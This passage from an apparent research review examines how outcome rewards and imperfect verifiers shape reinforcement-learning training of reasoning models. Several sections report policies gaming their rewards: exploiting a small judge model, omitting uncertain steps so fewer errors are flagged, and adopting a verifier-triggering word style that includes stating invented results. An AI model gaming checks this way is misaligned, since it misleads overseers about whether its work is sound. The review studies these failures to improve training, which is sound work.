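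The figure also depends on the judge. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark of solutions with known labels, and we can calculate how many solutions each judge flagged from the precision and recall they report. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 41% more solutions than were actually flawed, often because it objected to minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B flagged 7% more than were flawed, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct flagged 24% fewer.

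One of their examples shows how two errors can cancel. In a problem from AIME 2024, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers. Bob then lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in A, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

For a number $a$ there are $2^{a-1}$ sets with $a$ as their largest element, since each smaller number can be in or out. As a sum of different powers of two, 2,024 is

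$$2^{10}+2^9+2^8+2^7+2^6+2^5+2^3$$

so A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} and the sum is 55.

The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, made two mistakes:

- It used $2^{a-1}-1$ as the count, subtracting one for the empty set, although a set that contains $a$ can't be empty. With this formula, no choice of A gives exactly 2,024 sets.
- After some trial and error it settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which don't fit even its own formula. Their sum happens to be 55 as well.

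The verifier correctly accepts 55, and uniform credit reinforces every step, including both mistakes. Exact credit for each step would not solve the problem. The wrong formula probably lowered the chance of a correct answer, but the guess raised it from a small value to near certainty, so the guess would receive the most credit of any step.

### Flawed successes early and late in training

Ding and colleagues next grouped problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed successes were most common on problems it rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary outcome rewards, the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed at about 30% while its accuracy rose steadily, even though the pattern across problems suggests that flawed successes should disappear as a model improves.

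They then repeated the training but treated every flawed success as a failure. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with ordinary rewards, but ended clearly higher. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed successes help early on, when the model can produce few sound solutions, and later hold it back by reinforcing unreliable habits. This trial covered one model and one benchmark.

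Their method, FAPO, is designed to keep the early benefit. A sound success earns 1, a flawed success 0 and a failure −1. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each. While failures outnumber sound successes, the mean is negative, so a flawed success has a positive advantage. Once sound successes outnumber failures, its advantage becomes negative. The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight rollouts.

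| Group | Sound success | Flawed success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 failed | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 failed | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Using a trained 4-billion-parameter judge to detect flaws, FAPO raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell late in training in the ordinary runs but not in the FAPO runs. On AIME 2024, the share of correct answers that contained flaws fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. In a very small manual check, people found flaws in 4 of 20 correct answers from the ordinary model and in 2 of 20 from the FAPO model.

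The early benefit may be brief. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% without a penalty, 36.8% with the standard penalty and 39.6% with a harsher one. The harsher penalty makes the advantage of flawed successes negative when there is only one sound success for every two failures.

Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of steps that came before the first error. Accuracy rose faster at first and then stalled, because the policy had learned to leave out uncertain steps, which reduced the number of errors the judge found but left gaps in the reasoning.

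### Answers without a derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people examine correct answers from a small model trained with outcome rewards. They sorted the flaws in the reasoning into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was skipping a necessary check, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 15 cases the error did not affect the answer, as when a model finds $x=-5$ instead of 5 but the question asks only for $|x|$.

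The miracle steps of the title accounted for 21 cases. In these, the correct result suddenly appears after confused or failed attempts, with nothing to support it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to the answer, so they made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. Memorization during earlier training is a plausible explanation, since the problems were hard and most had a wide range of possible answers, but the experiment shows only a correlation.

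If a model can recall an answer, the reasoning it writes beforehand may contribute little to its success. The outcome reward still reinforces that reasoning, along with the jump to the answer.

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 that a trained judge gives the whole solution, again using a rubric for each problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one correct final answer, regardless of reasoning, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors with no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more complete derivations.

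This method still gives every step of a rollout the same credit. Its gains came from changing which rollouts the training reinforces, so they are not evidence that finer credit within a rollout helps. A single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the judge and decided which final solutions were sound. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias toward the rubric-trained model. They could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

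### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are especially common when the model chooses from a few options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, Ding and colleagues found flaws in 45.7% of the ordinary model's correct answers, three times the share on AIME 2024. Their penalty reduced the share only to 42.0%. They had trained on math problems with open answers, so the policy had little training in avoiding guesses.

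Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the chance that flawed reasoning ends at the right option as

$$(1-\lambda)s+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the chance of choosing the right option for some other bad reason, such as the wrong ones being easy to rule out.

Suppose a policy reasons soundly in 40% of its rollouts, always choosing correctly when it does, and guesses at random in the other 60%. With four options, lucky guesses make up 15% of all rollouts and 27% of rewarded ones. Their share of rewarded rollouts is 43% with two options and 13% with ten. When used to judge reasoning, the answer key therefore behaves like a verifier with random false positives at a rate of $1/n$, so J is 0.75 for four options and 0.5 for two. Training still favors sound reasoning,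 but more slowly. Elimination is more harmful than random guessing because the policy can learn it as a strategy. If $s$ is close to 1, careful reasoning earns almost no extra reward.

Guo and colleagues had a judge model label responses and had people check the labels. When they increased the number of answer options from two to ten, the rate of rewards for flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% to 9.5%. On a set of medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones reduced the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

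The choice of wrong options had a large effect on training. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and tested it on ten-option questions. It scored 46.98% after training with the most tempting wrong option, 46.66% with a randomly chosen one and 39.87% with the least tempting one. With the least tempting option, the model soon answered many questions correctly in every attempt and wrote shorter responses. Once it always answered a question correctly, it learned nothing more from that question.

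Many developers avoid the problem by removing the options from multiple-choice questions and asking for an open-ended answer. Guo and colleagues instead generated new wrong options and kept those the model most often chose. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.62% on five tests after training on medical questions with the new options, compared with 40.89% with the original options and 40.83% with no options. Multiple-choice questions are therefore usable for training, provided that flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong option.

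### Correct steps and consequential steps

These audits all measure whether a step is correct, but assigning credit requires knowing whether the step changed the chance of success. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this for every sentence in 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. From the first set, they kept only continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, then compared the final answers between the two sets.

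Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier result influenced the final answer more than calculations did, although calculations were the most common type. In one solution, the model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary digits, and the model was on track to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. The expected accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. The later arithmetic was correct and necessary, but the model would usually have done it anyway once it had the plan.

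The result depends on how one removes a sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, points out that the content of a deleted sentence often reappears later in the solution, so it proposes measuring the effect of keeping that content out altogether. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) alters the model's parameters to disturb the computation behind a step, rather than deleting the step, and then measures the change in the model's confidence in the answer.

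In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared the measured importance of reasoning steps with judges' opinions. They generated 50 continuations after every step of thousands of solutions by small Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the solution's own final answer (for successful solutions, the chance of success) by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and even fewer when its thinking mode was on.

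Many successful solutions didn't need a decisive step. With thinking on, 61% of the smallest model's solutions were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step onward. Xie and colleagues cut their solutions into much larger steps, so their 38% and this 2% refer to steps of different sizes. Still, the comparison suggests that many steps with the wrong sign had little effect on the result.

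Whether a step is correct doesn't determine whether it affects the chance of success. The guess in Alice's problem was wrong and probably decisive. Du and colleagues give the opposite case, a logical formula that the model evaluates piece by piece. Each piece may be necessary for the answer, but if the model always evaluates a piece correctly, writing it down doesn't change the chance of success, so its step credit is zero.

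Steps that matter are also hard to recognize from their wording. In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to check for an error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of point A. The first check didn't change the chance of a correct answer, but the second found a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps and scored their rankings on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.02. Even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.6, because the measured labels are noisy. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that. Models trained on the measured values did much better on failed solutions, scoring 0.28 to 0.30, perhaps partly because the consequential step there is often just the sentence that states the answer. On successful solutions they scored only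 0.065 to 0.10, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

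## Experiments that corrupt the reward on purpose

Audits show which steps an outcome reward mislabels when the verifier mostly works. To find out how a faulty verifier affects training, researchers take a nearly perfect verifier, corrupt its outputs at a known rate during training, and test the resulting policy with the uncorrupted verifier. Any difference from a run trained without the corruption then comes from the corruption or from chance.

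### Flipping verdicts at random

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-cited experiment in which up to 40% of the rewards had the wrong value. According to Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, accuracy in that study still rose by 67 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a loss of about 3% relative to clean training. They doubt, however, that randomly flipped rewards resemble the errors of real verifiers.

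Rad and colleagues tested the prediction that learning reverses when J, which measures how much better the verifier is than random guessing, falls below zero. In each run, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems for two passes through the data, with a different level of reward corruption. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a finer sweep on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward is the share of tests that a program passes. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they with probability $p$ inverted every test result for all 16 rollouts in the group.

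Qwen3-8B began with an average reward of 0.487 and reached 0.890 late in clean training. With reward flip rates from 5% to 20%, it ended less than one percentage point below clean training. The drop was 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. Each rate had only three to six runs, and the test set had 90 problems, so the small differences are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

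Part of the damage at a 40% flip rate was lower reliability. In the best checkpoints, the share of problems solved in a single attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%. Since J is only 0.2 at this flip rate, slower learning could also explain some of the loss, and a longer run might recover that part.

At 50% flips, the test results carry no information on average, yet the average peak reward was still 0.599, well above the starting value. The researchers did not corrupt the penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block. Early responses often ran out of tokens before they gave an answer, so some of the improvement at every flip rate may come from learning to finish and present the code. The gain at 50% flips did not last, and late in training the average reward was 0.355, with very large differences between runs.

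There is less evidence from other tasks and models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, single runs reached 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% flips and 60.3% with 30% flips. On the Python problems, Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 with clean rewards, so a late decline alone doesn't show that noise caused a collapse.

### Why flipping a whole group costs less

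Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. They flipped all the results in a group, one test's results across a group, all the results for a rollout, or individual results. The table shows the average reward at the end of training.

| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole groups | 0.883 | 0.895 |
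| One test across a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Single rollouts | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips that hit a whole group cost less in both models, although most of these figures rest on one or two runs.

The algebra for whole groups is simple. Inverting a group changes each reward $r_i$ to $1-r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If $A$ stands for the clean advantages, the average after corruption is

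$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

When 10% of rewards are flipped, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its original size. This holds for groups without format penalties and before clipping, which limits the size of updates.

Flipping the rewards of single rollouts gives each rollout the same average reward as flipping whole groups at the same rate, but a different average advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each corrupted group. The two cases can be compared for pass-or-fail rewards using the formula of Rad and colleagues. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is 4.59 with clean rewards. It shrinks to 3.67 when 10% of groups are flipped and to 2.31 when 10% of single rollouts are flipped.

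The difference is clearest in groups where every rollout fails. Inverting such a group turns sixteen zeros into sixteen ones, so all advantages stay at zero. If each rollout instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one of the sixteen failures will be marked correct 81% of the time. A single false success would get an advantage of +3.87, which would push the model strongly toward a wrong answer on a prompt that should have contributed nothing to the update.

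Whole-group errors with the same rates can have different effects. In a further experiment, Plesner and colleagues used two independent random draws per group. One could turn all passes into fails, and the other could turn all fails into passes. If only one of these changes happens, all rewards in the group become equal and the advantages vanish. With both rates at 10%, the group's rewards are unchanged 81% of the time, all equal 18% of the time and reversed 1% of the time. In the main experiment at 10%, they are unchanged 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time. The two designs have the same false-positive rate, false-negative rate and average update, but for a given group, the variance of the update is half as large with two draws.

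Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates in the two-draw design leaves these probabilities unchanged. The researchers tested 25 combinations of the two rates, but according to their analysis, the results can't show which kind of error is worse.

### False positives and false negatives compared

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) injected each kind of error separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on math with GRPO and with their own method, VEPO, which gives extra weight to accepted rollouts that the policy rarely generates. The table shows the average accuracy on six benchmarks over three runs.

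| Injected errors | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| 5% false negatives | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% false negatives | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| 5% false positives | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| 10% false positives | 46.8% | 48.8% |

At equal rates, false positives lowered scores two to four times as much as false negatives. Scores from the clean GRPO runs had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the losses from false negatives may be partly chance. The 1.6-point loss from 10% false positives is harder to attribute to chance. The greater harm from false positives agrees with the theory for hard prompts.

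VEPO has an additional weakness because it gives its bonus to any accepted rollout. Fu and colleagues show that false positives therefore cause it to reward variety among wrong answers, which it was designed to avoid. In these runs, VEPO still stayed about two points ahead of GRPO at every noise level.

### Errors with a pattern

The flips so far were random, but a language model used as a judge may make systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at a true reward of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

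Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. This looks like a policy learning to exploit its judge. However, each judge was used in only one run, and the share of wrong acceptances also depends on how many wrong programs the policy writes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad judge from that of the bad policy it trained.

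In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues avoided this problem by building known patterns of error into an otherwise perfect verifier. Two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, learned to add and subtract long decimals. With the perfect verifier, their accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on the final accuracy.

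Systematic false negatives also mainly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Both models found ways around the language check and then learned the arithmetic. A policy can recover like this only if it can avoid the error. If a verifier rejected every answer in some field of knowledge, the policy could learn nothing from that field.

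Systematic false positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were roughly right, almost every rollout earned the reward by about step 50. The advantages then vanished, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues also cut the accepted range in half by allowing errors in only one direction. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final result was worse, probably because the reward pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

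In another experiment, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. The models adopted the whole style of answer in which the word tends to appear, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. With one word, that style was a polite opening followed by sound arithmetic, and accuracy stalled. With another, the style included stating an invented result instead of calculating it, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Uniform credit makes this kind of learning easy because it reinforces the whole style along with the word.

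Egashira and colleagues measure how harmful a pattern is by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that all rollouts containing the pattern would get with a perfect verifier. For example, in a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the clean advantage is +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. A pattern that appears in both correct rollouts and two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58.

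The researchers then repeated the training with many three-token patterns, one run for each. A pattern's initial frequency and its conditional advantage both mattered.

| Pattern at the start of training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Often spreads with correct work, and accuracy stalls | Usually fades, with little effect |

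A developer can estimate how often a known pattern occurs from a sample of rollouts. Estimating its conditional advantage also requires correct verdicts on those rollouts, and someone has to suspect the pattern first. The initial false-positive rate is easier to estimate, but the experiment with one-sided errors shows that it is a poor guide.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key affects all rollouts on a problem, and does so again each time the problem comes up. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, by contrast, a problem came up about 33 times in 260 training steps, each time with a new random draw. At a 10% flip rate, about 30 of these updates would be correct.

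Zhu and Kang studied persistent reward noise. They started with a dataset from Shao and colleagues, who had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on wrong answers the model itself had produced. Shao and colleagues reported that its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5% of the accuracy from clean training, which suggested that correct labels hardly mattered.

Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. Some questions have several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognize that two forms of an answer were equivalent. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each question, compared the labels with these lists using software and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 questions, and found no correct labels in the last sample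 of 100.

After training on the cleaned set of wrong labels, the model's accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC, an easier contest, than after clean training. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training on wrong labels may therefore have taught the model little more than how to present an answer.

Training on wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems that the model could solve. The trained model beat the untrained one when each had one attempt per problem, but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when each had several. It also wrote shorter answers, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after training on clean labels.

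Zhu and Kang explain this as a loop of confirmation bias. The wrong labels are answers the model already tends to give, so it matches them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 9% lower. J is negative when the model often matches wrong labels.

Using random numbers as labels did even more damage, reducing accuracy below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that a random number almost never matches a response, so in most groups every response gets zero reward and the group contributes nothing to the update. The remaining groups reinforce a wrong answer that happened to match the label, and its advantage is large because it is the only match in its group.

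These results conflict less with the experiments on random flips than the titles suggest. With 10% wrong labels, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5%. This is within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% flips, which runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.8. The two groups differ more in how they describe such a loss. Zhu and Kang stress that they found no safe level of noise, since accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew.

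When half of the labels were wrong, five modified training algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO and 3.1% to 7.3% worse than GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five corrects rewards using known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. The correction assumes that errors are random, but these errors depended on the question.

Zhu and Kang also tested labels with natural human errors. They used BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Because so many examples had errors, the result is stronger evidence about badly flawed datasets than about occasional mistakes.

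### Rewards with no information

Shao and colleagues also tried rewards unrelated to the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Unlike random labels, which reward only responses that match a particular number, random rewards give every response the same chance of being rewarded. J is then zero, so theory predicts random drift instead of improvement.

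The effect was much weaker in Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the model generated the rollout. Both limits apply to a token with a probability of 1%, but only the lower limit affects a token at 90%, which can't rise by 20% without exceeding 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping leaves a small net push toward tokens that are already likely. This could strengthen a useful habit the model already has, such as Qwen2.5-Math's frequent reasoning in the style of program code, which seems to help it with math.

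Plesner and colleagues show algebraically that clipping can have an effect even when the reward is uninformative. If all the rewards in a group are flipped together with 50% probability, the clipped objective is flat on average while token probabilities stay within the clipping limits, and it pushes them back when they move outside. But this effect may be too small to explain a gain of 21 points.

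Another explanation is contamination, where the model's earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorized answers.

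The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a signal and that gains also occur outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipping under random rewards mainly as a change in entropy. It also argues that its training problems do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This makes it less likely that the model had already seen those problems, but it doesn't settle whether the model had memorized the test.

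More recent experiments also suggest that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of a model on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. It also replaced the math problems with random tokens, and the results depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem. Its explanation is that an informative prompt can draw out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then make more common.

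Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. In experiments with flipped rewards, a Qwen model's progress on an old math benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the reward. Plesner and colleagues left mathematics out of their study partly for this reason.

### Small noise that speeds up training

Researchers have also added noise to the reward to improve training. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a small random number to each reward, usually between −0.05 and 0.05. These numbers are far too small to make a failure look like a success, so J remains 1.

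Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about the same accuracy in 1,000 steps with this noise as in 9,000 without it. Its final accuracy was also higher with the noise, at 90.76% instead of 89.07% on the school problems of GSM8K and 52.55% instead of 48.01% on the harder MATH dataset. Because random rewards can improve Qwen models, the researchers repeated the GSM8K test with Llama and Mistral models, which also learned faster with the noise.

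Wei, Yu and colleagues start their explanation with plain GRPO, whose updates can shrink almost to zero when rewards are equal within most groups, and can suddenly become large when a rare success appears. Random noise averages to zero and, before GRPO's normalization, leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. They argue that the noise keeps the policy moving through flat regions and encourages exploration.

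GRPO's normalization makes the effect larger than the size of the noise suggests. In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, noise with a standard deviation of 0.029, which matches the main experimental setting, changes each advantage by only about 0.07. If the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, their rewards differ only by the noise. GRPO then divides by the noise's own standard deviation, which makes the random advantages about as large as ordinary ones, so training on these groups amounts to training on random rewards.

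Two further experiments support the idea that the benefit comes from breaking ties. In the first, Wei, Yu and colleagues used a reward model that already gave graded scores, and the added noise made no visible difference. In the second, they varied the amount of noise. A range of 0.01 helped little, 0.05 worked best and 0.5 reduced performance. At 0.5, the noise is about two thirds as large as the standard deviation of rewards in the group with two successes, so it begins to hide real differences.

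The theoretical argument is less convincing. It relies on a result that the minimum training time falls as the variance of the reward grows. That result concerns a reward function that gives different responses different scores, but fresh random noise carries no information about which response is better. A lower minimum also makes faster training possible but doesn't guarantee it. It remains unclear why random updates on uniform groups should improve the policy, and the answer may depend on the same tendencies of the starting model that are at issue in the dispute over random rewards.

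### Accurate answers with useless steps

Nearly all these experiments judge training by the accuracy of final answers. A policy can score well on that measure even if it has learned steps that contribute nothing. Egashira and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy when they alternated between their faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every ten training steps was enough to restore most of the progress where accuracy had previously stalled, but it was needed every second step where accuracy had collapsed.

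In most cases, however, the policy kept the behavior that triggered the false positives and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so only the perfect one still provided a useful signal. Accuracy recovered, but the answers still contained behavior unrelated to solving the problem.

Accuracy can also rise without a clear change in the quality of reasoning. In a blind audit of correct answers from a larger 7-billion-parameter model, Fu and colleagues found sound reasoning in 92.5% of the GRPO answers and 93.0% of the VEPO answers, a difference that chance could easily explain. VEPO's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than GRPO's.

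Such an experiment reveals little about single steps because, with whole-group flips, the factor $(1-2p)$ applies equally to every token in a rollout. The average update can therefore keep its direction under heavy noise, but even without noise it gives helpful and harmful steps in the same rollout equal credit. To learn whether noise changes which steps a policy comes to rely on, researchers would have to measure step credit after clean and corrupted training. Plesner and colleagues, Egashira and colleagues, and Zhu and Kang measured the results of whole rollouts instead.

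## Training with real verifiers, and correcting their errors

In the experiments with corrupted rewards, the researchers chose the errors. The errors of an ordinary answer checker, test suite or judge model come from how it was built, and developers rarely know how many there are. Most verifiers err mainly in one direction, either accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones, and the direction affects both the training and the choice of remedy.

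### Which way verifiers err

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four math datasets. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. On a set of general science questions, one of them accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

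When a checker rejects a correct answer, the cause is often trivial. For example, it may reject "180 minutes" because the key has "3 hours". Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that one math checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it correct, and a manual check of 200 such answers confirmed all but one. Differences in language caused the most wrong rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

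The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false-negative rate. Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly, and the checker wrongly rejects 14% of those answers and rejects all the incorrect ones. Wrongful rejections are 11% of all answers but 36% of the rejected ones, so the two measurements are compatible.

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every way a program might be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, sampled programs from two Qwen3 models on three coding benchmarks and ran the public tests, the small set published with each problem. Between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were wrong. The highest percentages came from TACO, a hard benchmark, even though the tests there caught 82% to 88% of the wrong programs,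 because correct programs were rare. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the smaller model's programs were correct, so the wrong programs that passed outnumbered them.

Model judges err mostly by accepting wrong solutions. When the same two models looked for errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems, they flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Their rejections were right at least 95% of the time, but they rejected too few solutions to be of much use as a reward. The table compares several verifiers. The error rates for TACO and the olympiad problems, and all the values of J, are calculated from the published figures.

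| Verifier and task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Public tests, TACO (Qwen3-4B) | 12.1% | 0% | 0.88 | Xu, He and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Gupta and Joshi |
| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS (code) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
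| Qwen3-4B on its own olympiad solutions | 87.5% | 0.5% | 0.12 | Xu, He and colleagues |

AceMath-7B-RM is an exception among the models because it rejects far too many answers. But El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Test suites have exceptions too. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model wrote tests to repair a weak suite, and 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct reference solution. They conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on its general type.

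Settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In another audit from their survey, four configurations of common math checkers were given the same set of answers, all equivalent to the answer key, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A developer who reports only "a rule-based verifier" therefore tells readers little about its error rate.

### Repairing wrongful rejections

Wrongful rejections do the most harm when they remove every correct rollout in a group. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 hard math problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and had language models recheck every verdict. On average, the rule checker had wrongly rejected about 20% of the rollouts. Early in training, it found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, but the recheck reduced that to 35%. The policy should have learned something from the 15% of problems where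 only the recheck found a correct rollout, but all eight rollouts received the same reward, so their advantages were zero.

The remedy, TinyV, is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers the rule checker has rejected, so it can't undo a correct acceptance. It adds about 6% to the training time. But it can introduce new false positives, and Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how many.

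With TinyV, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, which Xu, Li and colleagues had assembled from problems with hard-to-check answers. On the other three, the averages rose only from 49.5% to 49.7% and from 55.3% to 56.9%. A rule checker graded those three and may have missed some of the improvement. The training problems were also ones where the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary dataset.

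Huang and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with an existing 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second judge. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule checker alone, and training took 25.7% longer. Longer training did not close the gap. On general science, where the rule checker misses more, the gain was 3.6 points.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

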